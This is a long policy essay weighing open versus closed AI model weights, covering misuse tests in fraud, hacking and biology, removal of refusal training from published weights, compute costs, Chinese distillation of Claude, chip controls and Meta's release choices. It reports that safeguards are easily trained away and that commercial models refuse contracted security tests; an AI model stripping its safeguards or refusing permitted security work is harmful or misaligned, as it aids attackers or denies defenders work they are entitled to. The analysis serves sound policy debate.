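The record is also likely to understate the misuse of open weights, because a criminal who runs a model at home leaves no logs with the developer, and investigators usually see only the victim's side. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* examines a ransomware attack on a British school in September 2026. The attacker retried failed commands every 40 to 101 seconds, regardless of how much had to be rewritten, which suggested that a language model was rewriting them. Investigators at the security company Bitdefender could not tell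 which model it was or whether it ran on the attacker's own machine. Open weights might be involved in many such cases or in very few.

### Tests of fraud, hacking and biology

For fraud, the extra help seems small. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) tested models on romance scams, impersonating a company's chief executive, and identity theft. The researchers worked with police and policy experts, and sometimes split a criminal plan into harmless-looking questions, as a real fraudster might. Two open models without their safeguards gave the most useful answers, but the researchers concluded that models gave relatively little help overall unless the user worked hard to get around their safeguards. The study measured only the information models provided, not the labour a fraudster saves by using a model to write to a thousand victims at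 once.

Open models are much more useful for hacking. In the simulated company network described earlier, where a full attack takes 32 steps, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The best American closed models averaged 28.5. The tests measured what models can do alone, not how much they help a beginner, but a beginner needs to know much less when a model can complete half of an attack unaided. Real attacks would be harder, since the tests gave the models a way into an undefended network.

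There is less direct evidence on biology, and much of it is old. In 2023, researchers at MIT asked hackathon participants to find out how to obtain a dangerous virus, using both the ordinary version of Llama 2 and one without safeguards. The ordinary version usually refused, while the other gave some participants nearly all the key information. The study had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not show how much the model had helped. In a RAND experiment published in January 2024, some teams planned a biological attack with a language model and the internet, and others with the internet alone. Experts judged the two sets of plans about equally workable.

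Models have improved greatly since then. In an April 2025 test of practical problems in virology laboratories, OpenAI's o3 answered 44 per cent of the questions correctly. Expert virologists, who could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialities, averaged 22 per cent. Later open models have matched o3 in general ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers introduced extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that new models would help novices make biological weapons. But growing a virus takes equipment and practical skill as well as correct answers. The evidence for a large danger from open models is therefore much stronger in hacking than in biology, though misjudging the danger in biology could lead to far more deaths.

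### What remains of the safeguards

Several results described earlier show that refusal training survives poorly once people have the weights. UK AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks when UK AISI and CAISI asked it to.

Publication also weakens safeguards that protect people who never use the model. A closed service can add hidden marks to its text, images or video that identify them as AI-generated. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a developer can't enforce such marks once the weights are published, which makes deepfakes and fraudulent messages harder to detect.

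Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, it trained a version to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, and found that even this version did less well than the closed model o3. OpenAI therefore based its decision to publish on the model's limited abilities, not on its safeguards. The safeguards would have been a poor basis, because hundreds of versions without them followed, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

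In October 2026 Moonshot AI tried to limit the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing material about hacking from its training. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026), the model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures, but still beat the previous Kimi model.

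This is a modest reduction. A model that programs well can infer a lot about hacking, and Moonshot did not want to weaken its model's programming ability. An attacker could also train the model on the missing material, though that would take more effort and expertise than removing its refusals.

### The cost of running a large model

Nathan Lambert responds to fears about wide access by arguing that far fewer people can afford to run a very large model than can download it. Writing in Interconnects in April 2026, he guessed that a model like Claude Mythos Preview might have eight trillion weights. Running it would take something like 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day. An open version would give the best attackers better tools, he argues, but "it won't be handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet."

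Lambert warns against treating his figures as exact, but they fit a simple calculation. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so at one byte per weight, 100 of them have just enough memory for eight trillion weights. The same rate of $100 per chip per day gives a rough minimum daily cost for smaller models.

| Model | H100 chips needed to hold the weights | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| The modified Qwen that The Gentlemen discussed (35 billion weights) | 1 | $100 |
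| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 35 | $3,500 |
| Lambert's guess at a Mythos-sized model (8 trillion) | 100 | $10,000 |

These costs would deter most teenagers but not a successful ransomware gang, since a single ransom can run to hundreds of thousands of dollars and even the largest model in the table would cost $70,000 for a week. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore expects misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. That group excludes many people but includes the criminals who already do the most damage.

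An attacker can also avoid renting chips by using a hosting company, which spreads the cost of a model over thousands of customers and charges each only for what they use. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could both solve every time cost 28 cents each with DeepSeek and $12.50 with Claude. The host can keep logs and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. But several companies may host the same open model, and the attacker can choose the one that monitors its customers least.

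Cost therefore protects well against people who need a very large model, want to run it privately and have little money. A lone terrorist with a few hundred questions about biology might fit that description but would need the chips for only a day or two.

### Whether wide access favours defenders

Elsewhere in the letter, Zuckerberg argued that when everyone has similar models, larger actors can use their greater computing power to check smaller ones, and he gave Meta's protection of its social networks as an example. Mowshowitz replies that Meta can protect its networks because it has better tools than the people attacking them. Giving the attackers the same model would leave Meta with only its advantage in computing power.

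Computing power helps with some kinds of defence. A large software company can afford to have a model search every new version of its code for flaws, while a gang can search only part of it. The company can also repair those flaws before anyone else sees the code. But it can't make its customers install repairs, and many victims have no larger organisation protecting them. The attacker in the British school case used mostly tools that come with Windows. Computing power at Meta also can't change a victim's reused password. In the operation by the partners of INC and The Gentlemen, one such password opened a victim's servers, its backups and the systems that managed its security.

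Supporters of open weights also argue that defenders need unrestricted models at least as much as attackers do. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that commercial models regularly refuse security tests even when the tester has a contract and written permission. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had reduced their refusals for a test, while Hugging Face's staff had to work with models that still refused. Academics have a similar problem. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that some companies give special access to people who study defence, but that researchers who study attacks find it much harder to get.

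Uren explains that better filters won't solve this because the same request can come from an attacker or a security tester, and a model can't tell which without knowing more about the user. But a developer can check who its customers are, and Mishcon de Reya itself thinks graded access with real accountability would be better than a choice between unrestricted and heavily restricted models. Such access would meet most of the need, except for organisations whose data can't leave their own machines.

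The law firm also writes that closed weights hinder "the lower tiers of attacker" but do little against anyone who can steal or train a model. It means this as a criticism, but nearly all criminals belong to those lower tiers, so keeping weights closed can be worthwhile even if a foreign intelligence service gets around it.

It is unclear whether wide access to AI models favours attackers or defenders in hacking. Software developers probably benefit because they can search for flaws before release, but schools and small businesses are probably worse off because they are slow to install security updates and attackers can now work faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that AI was already making attackers more productive at choosing targets, deceiving people and writing malware. The balance may shift over time as years of searching leave fewer flaws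 in the most important software.

Amodei's claim that biology favours the attacker is more persuasive. In his statement for Anthropic, he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme, as an example of how slow defence is. The first vaccines took a record time of about 11 months to go from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval, and vaccinating most people took much longer. By contrast, a software company can send a fix to a billion computers in a day.

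One objection is that defence can begin before an outbreak. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recommend closer screening of synthetic DNA orders, which could stop an attacker who knows exactly what to do but can't get the materials. Amodei assumes that the materials will be widely available. He presents the claim that a model could replace laboratory skill only as a worry, and gives no evidence for it in the statement.

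Even if the danger is smaller than claimed, publishing a model with dangerous biological abilities would do little for defence. Relatively few people develop vaccines or screen DNA orders, and a developer could check them all and give them access to a closed model. Most benign users would lose nothing if a published model contained little information about making viruses more dangerous. Hacking is different because the skill overlaps with ordinary programming, and Moonshot could remove only part of it.

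The argument from theft is also weakest in biology. A large state already employs virologists and does not need a stolen model to make a biological weapon. It also has a strong reason not to start a pandemic, which would kill its own people too. Most of the added danger would come from small groups that aren't deterred by that risk, and they would get the model if it were published but probably not through theft.

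### When similar Chinese weights are already public

The strongest reply to all these worries is that a criminal who can't download an American model will download a Chinese one. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similarly capable models. Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open Chinese models. Uren calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for a time when everyone can run a model like Mythos on a desktop computer.

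Stoica is right about many releases, because criminals would gain very little if an American company published a model no better at hacking than GLM-5.3. But the best closed models are still months ahead, and publishing one would give criminals something they can't get from China yet.

The argument also assumes that Chinese developers will keep publishing whatever they can build. Moonshot said of Kimi K3.1 Pro that it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Baptista reports that a week earlier the Chinese government had proposed export controls that would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious programs and would restrict tools for finding flaws. The rules were still a draft, and Moonshot's promise leaves it free to publish anything that another company has already matched. If several developers make the same promise,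 the first to publish a better hacking model will change what the others consider acceptable. That developer might be an American company that published its best model because China could steal it anyway.

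## How much of a national lead open release gives away

Even if Chinese spies could steal any American model they wanted, publishing its weights would still give something away unless a stolen copy were as useful to China as a published one. The two are about equally useful to an intelligence service that wants to break into a few foreign networks, but a published copy is much more useful to China's software companies, universities and army units.

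### The limits of a stolen copy

A state that wants to hide a theft has to restrict who uses the stolen model, since wider use makes a leak or discovery more likely. A company that sold services abroad using the stolen model could face sanctions. If the weights are published, the same company can build a product with them, advertise it and export it.

Developers who publish weights usually also explain how they trained the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's paper on Llama 3.1, is more than 90 pages long. It describes training the largest model on 15.6 trillion tokens with up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and analyses 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of the work. The licence let any company with fewer than 700 million monthly users use the model for free, and let developers train other models on its output. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained two Llama models on answers from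 R1, its own reasoning model, and published the results, which it could not have done openly if the Llama weights had been stolen.

| | Stolen copy | Published copy |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | A few trusted teams | Any company, university or army unit |
| Instructions | Whatever the thief also took | Usually a technical paper and working code |
| Improvements by outsiders | Few, because outsiders don't have the model | Users worldwide share tools and modified versions |
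| Sale abroad | Risks exposure and sanctions | Most licences allow it |
| Newer version | Requires another theft | Arrives if the developer publishes again |

The first formula for the value of a release assumed that the rival would do equal harm with either copy. Let k be the usefulness of a stolen copy to the rival as a share of a published copy's usefulness. The value of a release is then

B − N − (1 − pk) × R

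where B is still the benefit to lawful users, N the harm from other downloaders, R the harm from the rival and p the likelihood of theft. With the earlier invented figures of 10, 4 and 30, and theft 90 per cent likely, the release was worth 3 units when k was 1. If a stolen copy is only half as useful, the release is worth −10.5. It breaks even when k is 0.89. Even if theft is certain, k has to be at least 0.8. So someone who is sure that China will steal the weights also has to believe that secrecy would barely hinder China in using them.

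China could get around some of the limits. A company with secret access to a stolen model could use it to produce training data for its own model, then sell that model as its own work. Others could then copy from the new model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes this point about distillation, arguing that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an ability, others can distil it freely. Copying this way takes time, though, and passes on only part of what the original model can do.

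Much of what publication adds for China is also harmless. A Shanghai hospital that uses an American model to summarise patient records doesn't threaten anyone, unless Americans regard China's prosperity as a loss in itself. If the main worry is espionage, k is probably close to 1 and the argument from theft holds up well. If the worry is that China's AI companies will catch up, k is lower, because many more developers can learn from a model they can freely use and discuss.

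### What neither copy supplies

The weights reveal a model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, but Banerjee thinks they reveal little else about how the developer made it. A developer that publishes weights can choose whether to publish its training methods too, but Banerjee expects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably also taken many of the methods. He also mentions a special case, in which a company has trained a model on its own internal documents and a thief can extract the methods by questioning it. A theft could therefore reveal more of the developer's training methods than a release would.

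A rival also needs to build the next model, and having the current model's weights helps more with this as models get better at AI research. Banerjee imagines OpenAI using an unreleased model that makes its research five times as fast. A lagging country that stole that model could speed up its own research and might overtake the leader. He sees much less value in stealing a model that can't speed up research. According to CNAS, the Chinese developer MiniMax says its M2.7 model has already assisted in its own training.

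A developer would be unlikely to publish a model it was still using to get ahead of competitors. For the models that would most help a rival build the next one, the realistic choice is therefore between good and poor security. Zuckerberg's argument applies to finished models on sale, and losing one of those does less to help a rival catch up. The rival would also need a large number of chips to run thousands of copies of it for research.

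### Llama and the Chinese army

The best-documented military use of American open weights in China is a modest system called ChatBIT. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper from that June by six Chinese researchers at three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research body. The researchers fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion weights, using about 100,000 records of military dialogue, to process intelligence and answer questions for people making operational decisions.

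The researchers said that ChatBIT beat some models that were about 90 per cent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured this or say whether the army used it. The model they started from had about a thirtieth as many weights as the largest Llama 3.1. Reuters also found a paper by two researchers at a state-owned aircraft maker with military ties, who had used Llama 2 to work on jamming strategies for airborne electronic warfare.

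Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its rules. A spokesperson called a single, outdated American model irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Joelle Pineau, then a head of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records a drop in the ocean compared with the trillions of tokens that developers use to train most models. This comparison is a little unfair, because fine-tuning needs far less data than the original training. Meta reported using fewer than 30,000 examples in the first stage of turning Llama 2 into a chatbot. But Pineau was right to doubt that ChatBIT could do much.

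A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would allow American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. Until then, the American army had obeyed Meta's rules on military use, which had not stopped the Chinese researchers.

ChatBIT, for example, was built on Llama by academics who probably would not have got the model through theft. Chinese spies who had stolen it from Meta would hardly have given it to people who wanted to publish a paper about it. The loss to the United States was still tiny, because Chinese companies had by then published models of about the same size, and the researchers could have built much the same thing on one of those.

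Since early 2025 the documented cases of Chinese military use have mostly involved Chinese models. CNAS reports that Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese company on a system powered by DeepSeek. In October 2025 Reuters described a dozen Chinese army procurement notices from that year that named DeepSeek. No Chinese military system built on a newer American open model seems to have come to light. The army may be hiding one, but it has little reason to use American weights while the best open models are Chinese. That would change if an American company published a model well ahead of the Chinese ones.

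### How close Kimi K3 came

Kimi K3 is the best recent test of whether closed weights protect a lead, because Moonshot AI came close to the leading American models without, as far as anyone knows, having their weights. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) says analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 until early 2027. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) went further in its headline, mainly because people comparing web pages built by different models had preferred Kimi's.

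Kimi K3 scored 1,679 on a frontend coding test, ahead of Fable 5's 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. But it solved only about 39 per cent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, while some American models solved close to 90 per cent. Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines many tests into one index, ranked Kimi K3 third, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot itself said that Kimi K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

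In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was six months behind, and at least four. He thought the gap had narrowed, though each month now brought more AI progress. He also pointed out that the model was nearly three times the size of its predecessor, an increase that explained many of its gains and would be hard to repeat soon.

Mowshowitz estimated the gap separately for the two main stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection, which takes huge numbers of chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with good examples and with problems whose solutions it can check. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz cites, put Kimi K3's pre-training about eight months behind. Mowshowitz thought the gap was smaller in post-training, partly because of distillation. If they are right, Moonshot was further behind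 in the stage that depended more on its own chips.

### The distillation dispute

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale, covert distillation of Fable 5. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into Kimi K3. A day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones.

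Moonshot had already responded to rumours of this kind. In *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, a Chinese newspaper report, Li (2026) quotes Huang Zhenxin, head of Moonshot's enterprise business, as saying that Kimi K3 was not a distilled replica of existing models and that its improvement came mainly from original work on its architecture. He cited a new training method that he said made 20 trillion tokens of data as useful as 40 trillion. His statement doesn't rule out that Moonshot also trained the model on some of Claude's answers.

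Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied to Kratsios by jokingly congratulating his own company on training a leading model "in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). He was counting from Fable 5's public release on 1 July to Kimi K3's on 15 July. But Anthropic had first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before Kimi K3 by the count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and suspended it a few days later until July. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable 5 for a few days in June and about two weeks in July.

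That is far too little time to pre-train a model with 2.8 trillion weights, so Xian is right that Moonshot can't have made Kimi K3 out of Fable 5. But it could be enough time to collect Fable 5's answers and use them in the last stage of post-training. Moonshot may also have learned from older Claude models. In February Anthropic had accused Moonshot of an earlier campaign, which Anthropic traced by matching details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

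The accusations became more specific in September, when an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), named Moonshot and five other firms and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) quotes the advisory's charge that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" for Kimi K3. OpenAI also accused Moonshot at the end of the month, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). China had rejected the earlier claims in July and insisted that its AI companies had made their progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

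Moonshot probably did distil Claude, but distillation probably explains only a small part of Kimi K3's performance. Dean Ball, who worked in the White House before he joined OpenAI, wrote that distillation could not explain that performance away. He is fairly credible on this point because his employer would benefit from the opposite conclusion. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, supports sanctions on companies that extract data by fraud, but expects stopping them to slow Chinese progress without halting it.

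CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, so Moonshot and DeepSeek together collected perhaps 30 to 75 billion tokens. That would be several times the 6.4 billion that DeepSeek is thought to have used in one important stage of R1's post-training, but less than half a per cent of the 20 trillion that Huang mentioned. Distilled data on this scale can therefore help a lot with post-training but very little with pre-training.

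Nobody can measure the effect of the distilled data exactly. CNAS explains that a researcher would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without it, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that only the companies have.

### Did closed weights protect anything?

An advocate of open release can point to Kimi K3 as proof that secrecy doesn't work. Anthropic kept its models' weights closed, but the Chinese company Moonshot still came within about half a year of Anthropic's best model. Moonshot may have copied the answers of Anthropic's models, which guarding the weights didn't prevent, or it may have done its own research, in which case the closed weights were protecting something China could soon make for itself.

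Defenders of secrecy can reply that a half-year lead is worth having, and that Moonshot would have had no gap to close if Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights. Moonshot could have run the whole model on the first day, without refusals or banned accounts, and started its own training from there. Kratsios wrote in an April memorandum that distillers can't reproduce everything an American model can do, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

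The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. A commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes gives the likely mechanism: Claude's safeguards refuse many hacking tasks, so a distiller gets few good answers to learn from. Someone with Claude's weights could train those refusals away. But Moonshot may instead have spent its effort elsewhere, and CNAS says analysts don't have enough information to tell whether a gap comes from incomplete copying or from a developer's priorities. The weakness did not last among Chinese developers, since Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits only weeks later.

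On balance the evidence favours keeping weights closed, though less strongly than American officials might like. Closed weights preserved a lead of several months on difficult tasks, and copying through the service did not remove it. But closed weights preserved that lead only because Chinese developers were still behind in their own research, and no security system can guarantee that they will stay behind.

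The distillation campaigns are also evidence against the theft premise. A developer with a stolen copy of Claude could question it on its own machines and would not need thousands of fraudulent accounts. If the American accusations are true, either China had not stolen the weights or the thief was not sharing them with the country's leading AI companies. In the second case, secrecy still limited the use of a stolen model, an effect Zuckerberg's argument overlooks. However, Chinese developers are so short of chips that even with stolen weights they might prefer to have American companies run the model for them.

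### What chip controls can preserve

Moonshot had the weights, the methods and the staff, but two days after Kimi K3 appeared it stopped selling new consumer subscriptions because demand was close to the limit of its computers. Li quotes Huang as saying that Moonshot had expected heavy traffic but not nearly so much. Other companies have had trouble getting enough chips too, so American export controls may not be the only cause. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been his company's problem and that the embargo on advanced chips was.

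A chip shortage limits a country most when it wants to use a model at scale. Lambert guesses that running one copy of a model the size of Mythos Preview takes about 100 H100 chips, which any large state can get. Chip controls therefore do almost nothing to stop a spy agency from using one copy of a stolen or published model to look for flaws in foreign software. They do much more to hinder a state that wants to run 10,000 copies for AI research, which would take about a million of these chips.

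The same shortage can help a country with more chips recover its lead. To take an example with invented figures, suppose that the United States publishes its best model, so that both countries start level, but American developers have five times as many chips. Suppose also that research speed rises with the square root of the number of chips, because extra chips help less and less. American developers would then work about 2.2 times as fast, and after a year their Chinese competitors would be 6.6 months behind again.

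The United States can recover its lead only if its next models stay closed. If American developers published each new model as soon as they finished it, Chinese developers would catch up every time. A spy who stole each model the day it was finished would have much the same effect. In both cases, chips would still let the United States use the models more widely than China, but its models would no longer be better.

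Chinese developers also get around the controls by smuggling chips, renting computers abroad and using chips made in China, according to CNAS, which still describes their chip shortage as large and growing. The White House accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad and using them for Kimi K3. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Huang has an obvious interest in selling more chips to China. If the White House is right, Kimi K3 is partly evidence of poor enforcement, and weaker evidence of what a Chinese company can do without American chips.

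Distillation weakens chip controls in a way that theft does not. When a Chinese developer collects Claude's answers through Anthropic's service to use as training data, American chips produce that data, which, as CNAS points out, frees the developer's own chips for other uses. A developer with stolen or published weights would have to produce the same data on its own chips or rent someone else's. An American government that relies on chip controls therefore has good reason to act against distillation too, whatever it thinks about publishing weights.

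Critics of the controls are partly right that scarcity has taught Chinese companies to use chips more efficiently. Huang said that Moonshot's new training method halved the cost of reaching a given level of performance, and the company says that changes in architecture and training made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor. But Moonshot publishes its main methods, so American developers can use them too, and they stay ahead because they have many more chips.

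The controls slow Chinese developers down, but they may also have encouraged them to compete with American companies by releasing their models openly. Ball guessed that China's usual preference for aggressive exports, combined with a shortage of chips for serving customers, accounts for about a quarter of the government's reason for allowing these releases. A company that can't run its model for the whole world can release it and let foreign hosting companies run it.

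### A world that builds on American models

Zuckerberg and the signatories of the July 2026 letter weigh a strategic gain against these losses. They expect that if the United States publishes good models, developers everywhere will build on them and American companies will set the standards.

China now has more of this gain than the United States. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a 2025 study of Hugging Face downloads, found that Chinese developers' models made up about 17 per cent of the total in the year to August 2025, and American developers' models just under 16 per cent. A year later, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were open Chinese ones.

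Some claims about adoption are greatly exaggerated. Fedasiuk, for example, writes that open Chinese models handle most of the world's AI workloads, and cites an item from a website about AI tools. OpenRouter's figures are a poor measure of adoption because its customers are mostly developers who compare prices, and the figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini directly. Download counts are a poor measure too, because an automated system may download the same file thousands of times, while a company may download a model once and use it for years.

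Moonshot appears to be growing fast from a small base. Huang said that its paying users abroad had increased by 400 per cent, but Li does not give the starting number. By mid-June the company was earning at a rate of more than $300 million a year, which is very little compared with OpenAI or Anthropic. Much of the world, then, already pays to build on closed American models.

Chinese models are not always much cheaper than American ones. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on leading models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. But *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) observes that Moonshot did not sell Kimi K3 as a discount substitute. Artificial Analysis found that an average task cost $0.94 with Kimi K3 and $1.04 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Chinese models that cost far less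 were weaker, such as GLM-5.2 at $0.32 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.04.

It is also unclear how much power a country gains when others adopt its open models, since the publisher can't cut users off. The country may gain indirectly through chips, because software written for one company's chips often runs poorly on another's. Huawei's Ascend chips supported DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp model on the day it was released in September 2025. If such models become standard in Asia or Africa, some buyers may choose Huawei's chips to run them, which would hurt Nvidia and slowly weaken American control over the chip supply.

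Ball argues that open models discourage companies from investing in the next generation, because companies can't earn as much from a leading model when customers can get one nearly as good for free. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this view. Still, if he is right, a country that published its best models would also slow its own developers, shrinking its lead even if no rival downloaded the weights.

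The United States could get most of the gain from adoption without publishing its best models. Developers who choose an open model compare it with other open models, so an American company needs only to offer something slightly better or cheaper than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. Chinese developers would learn little from a model that was barely ahead of their own. The company would have to keep publishing as Chinese models improved, but it could hold back any model that was still several months ahead.

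## Whether anyone applies the premise consistently

On 12 October 2026 Meta launched two models that its *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents as its most capable. It offered them through its API and its programming tool but withheld their weights. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which is the older Muse Spark 1.2 under a new name, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. If China can steal any closed model, withholding Muse Wonder's weights denies them to lawful users without keeping them from China.

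Critics of open release can be accused of similar inconsistency. Some call model weights vital to national security but protect them less well than that claim implies. The US government has also cut off lawful users of a closed model without doing anything to prevent theft of its weights.

### What Meta publishes and what it keeps

| Date | Model | What Meta did with it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | Shared the weights with approved researchers, one of whom apparently leaked them |
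| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Published the weights, along with Zuckerberg's letter |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Kept the weights closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Published the weights of this small model |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Launched it without deciding whether to publish the weights |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Offered it through an API and a programming tool |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Published the weights, as Muse Spark Open |

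Even in 2024, Meta was selective about what it released. It described much of Llama 3.1's training in a long paper but did not publish the training data. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, Mowshowitz writes that Meta keeps plenty of internal details to itself and tries to protect them, which he thinks is wise. But if China will steal whatever an American company hides, Meta has no more reason to guard those details from China than to guard the weights.

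In July 2025, a year after his letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, points out that Zuckerberg had allowed for this in 2024, when he said on a podcast that a significant change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to publish.

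Meta also now sells access to its models, which its business did not rely on in 2024. At launch, it offered the stronger version of Muse Wonder only to paying subscribers. It therefore has the same commercial reason as OpenAI to keep its best model closed, and this explains the pattern in the table better than any belief about whether spies will steal the weights.

*Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's most advanced model on the market on 10 August. Meta published the model's weights 66 days later, after launching two newer generations, so this was in effect a delayed release. The model in between, Muse Spark 1.3, is a more awkward case. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, described it as ahead of any Chinese model, but *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had not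 decided whether to publish it. Chinese spies would want a model like that, so by Zuckerberg's 2024 argument Meta should already have decided to publish the weights.

The licences are a smaller inconsistency. Muse Glimmer came with a "permissive" licence, but Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes "limited commercial terms" for the larger model, which many but not all developers can use for free. Such a licence costs some honest businesses money and does nothing to stop the Chinese army, and Zuckerberg objected to secrecy on the same grounds.

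### Zuckerberg's essay of August 2026

On 10 August Zuckerberg published Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words. It defends open models and discusses competition with China at length, but never argues that rivals will steal closed weights. His main argument is now about the balance of power. He argues that someone with the only superintelligent lawyer would win cases they deserved to lose, but that the courts would work better than they do today if everyone had one. He told Axios that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing.

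He still thinks an advantage in AI is short-lived, but for a different reason. Competitors copy innovations "within months", he writes, and so "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". This is hard to reconcile with dismissing secrecy. In the earlier example, withholding the weights delayed the rival by 2.3 months on average even when theft within six months was 90 per cent likely, and by the essay's standard a delay of that length is very valuable.

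Zuckerberg could reply that he meant customers, who always want the newest model, and that a spy agency's secret copy doesn't take any of them away from Meta. But in the next sentence he turns to national leadership and concludes that the United States should speed up its own developers and "slow geopolitical rivals". He praises export controls on chips for slowing those rivals, and warns that delaying American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk.

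The essay also allows the US government "potentially some period of advantage" in using advanced systems. Zuckerberg proposes that AI companies give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved partway through training, so that it can repair important systems before the model's release. If China steals each model as soon as it exists, the government will have no such advantage over China, though it could still have one over criminals, who can't steal the model. Sending checkpoints to the government would also create more copies that spies could try to steal.

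Elsewhere in the essay, he accepts that American companies might sometimes lead by more than a few months, and that taking longer to deal with new risks could then be safer. This makes sense only if the lead lasts while they wait. His 2024 proposal that the government and its allies use each advance first also depended on keeping the lead.

### How far Meta's defence succeeds

Meta's best defence is that weights, methods and chips are not equally easy to steal. This works well for chips, which nobody can copy like a file, so Zuckerberg can consistently call secrecy hopeless and chip controls useful. In the essay, he similarly expects physical materials in biology to be easier to control than knowledge.

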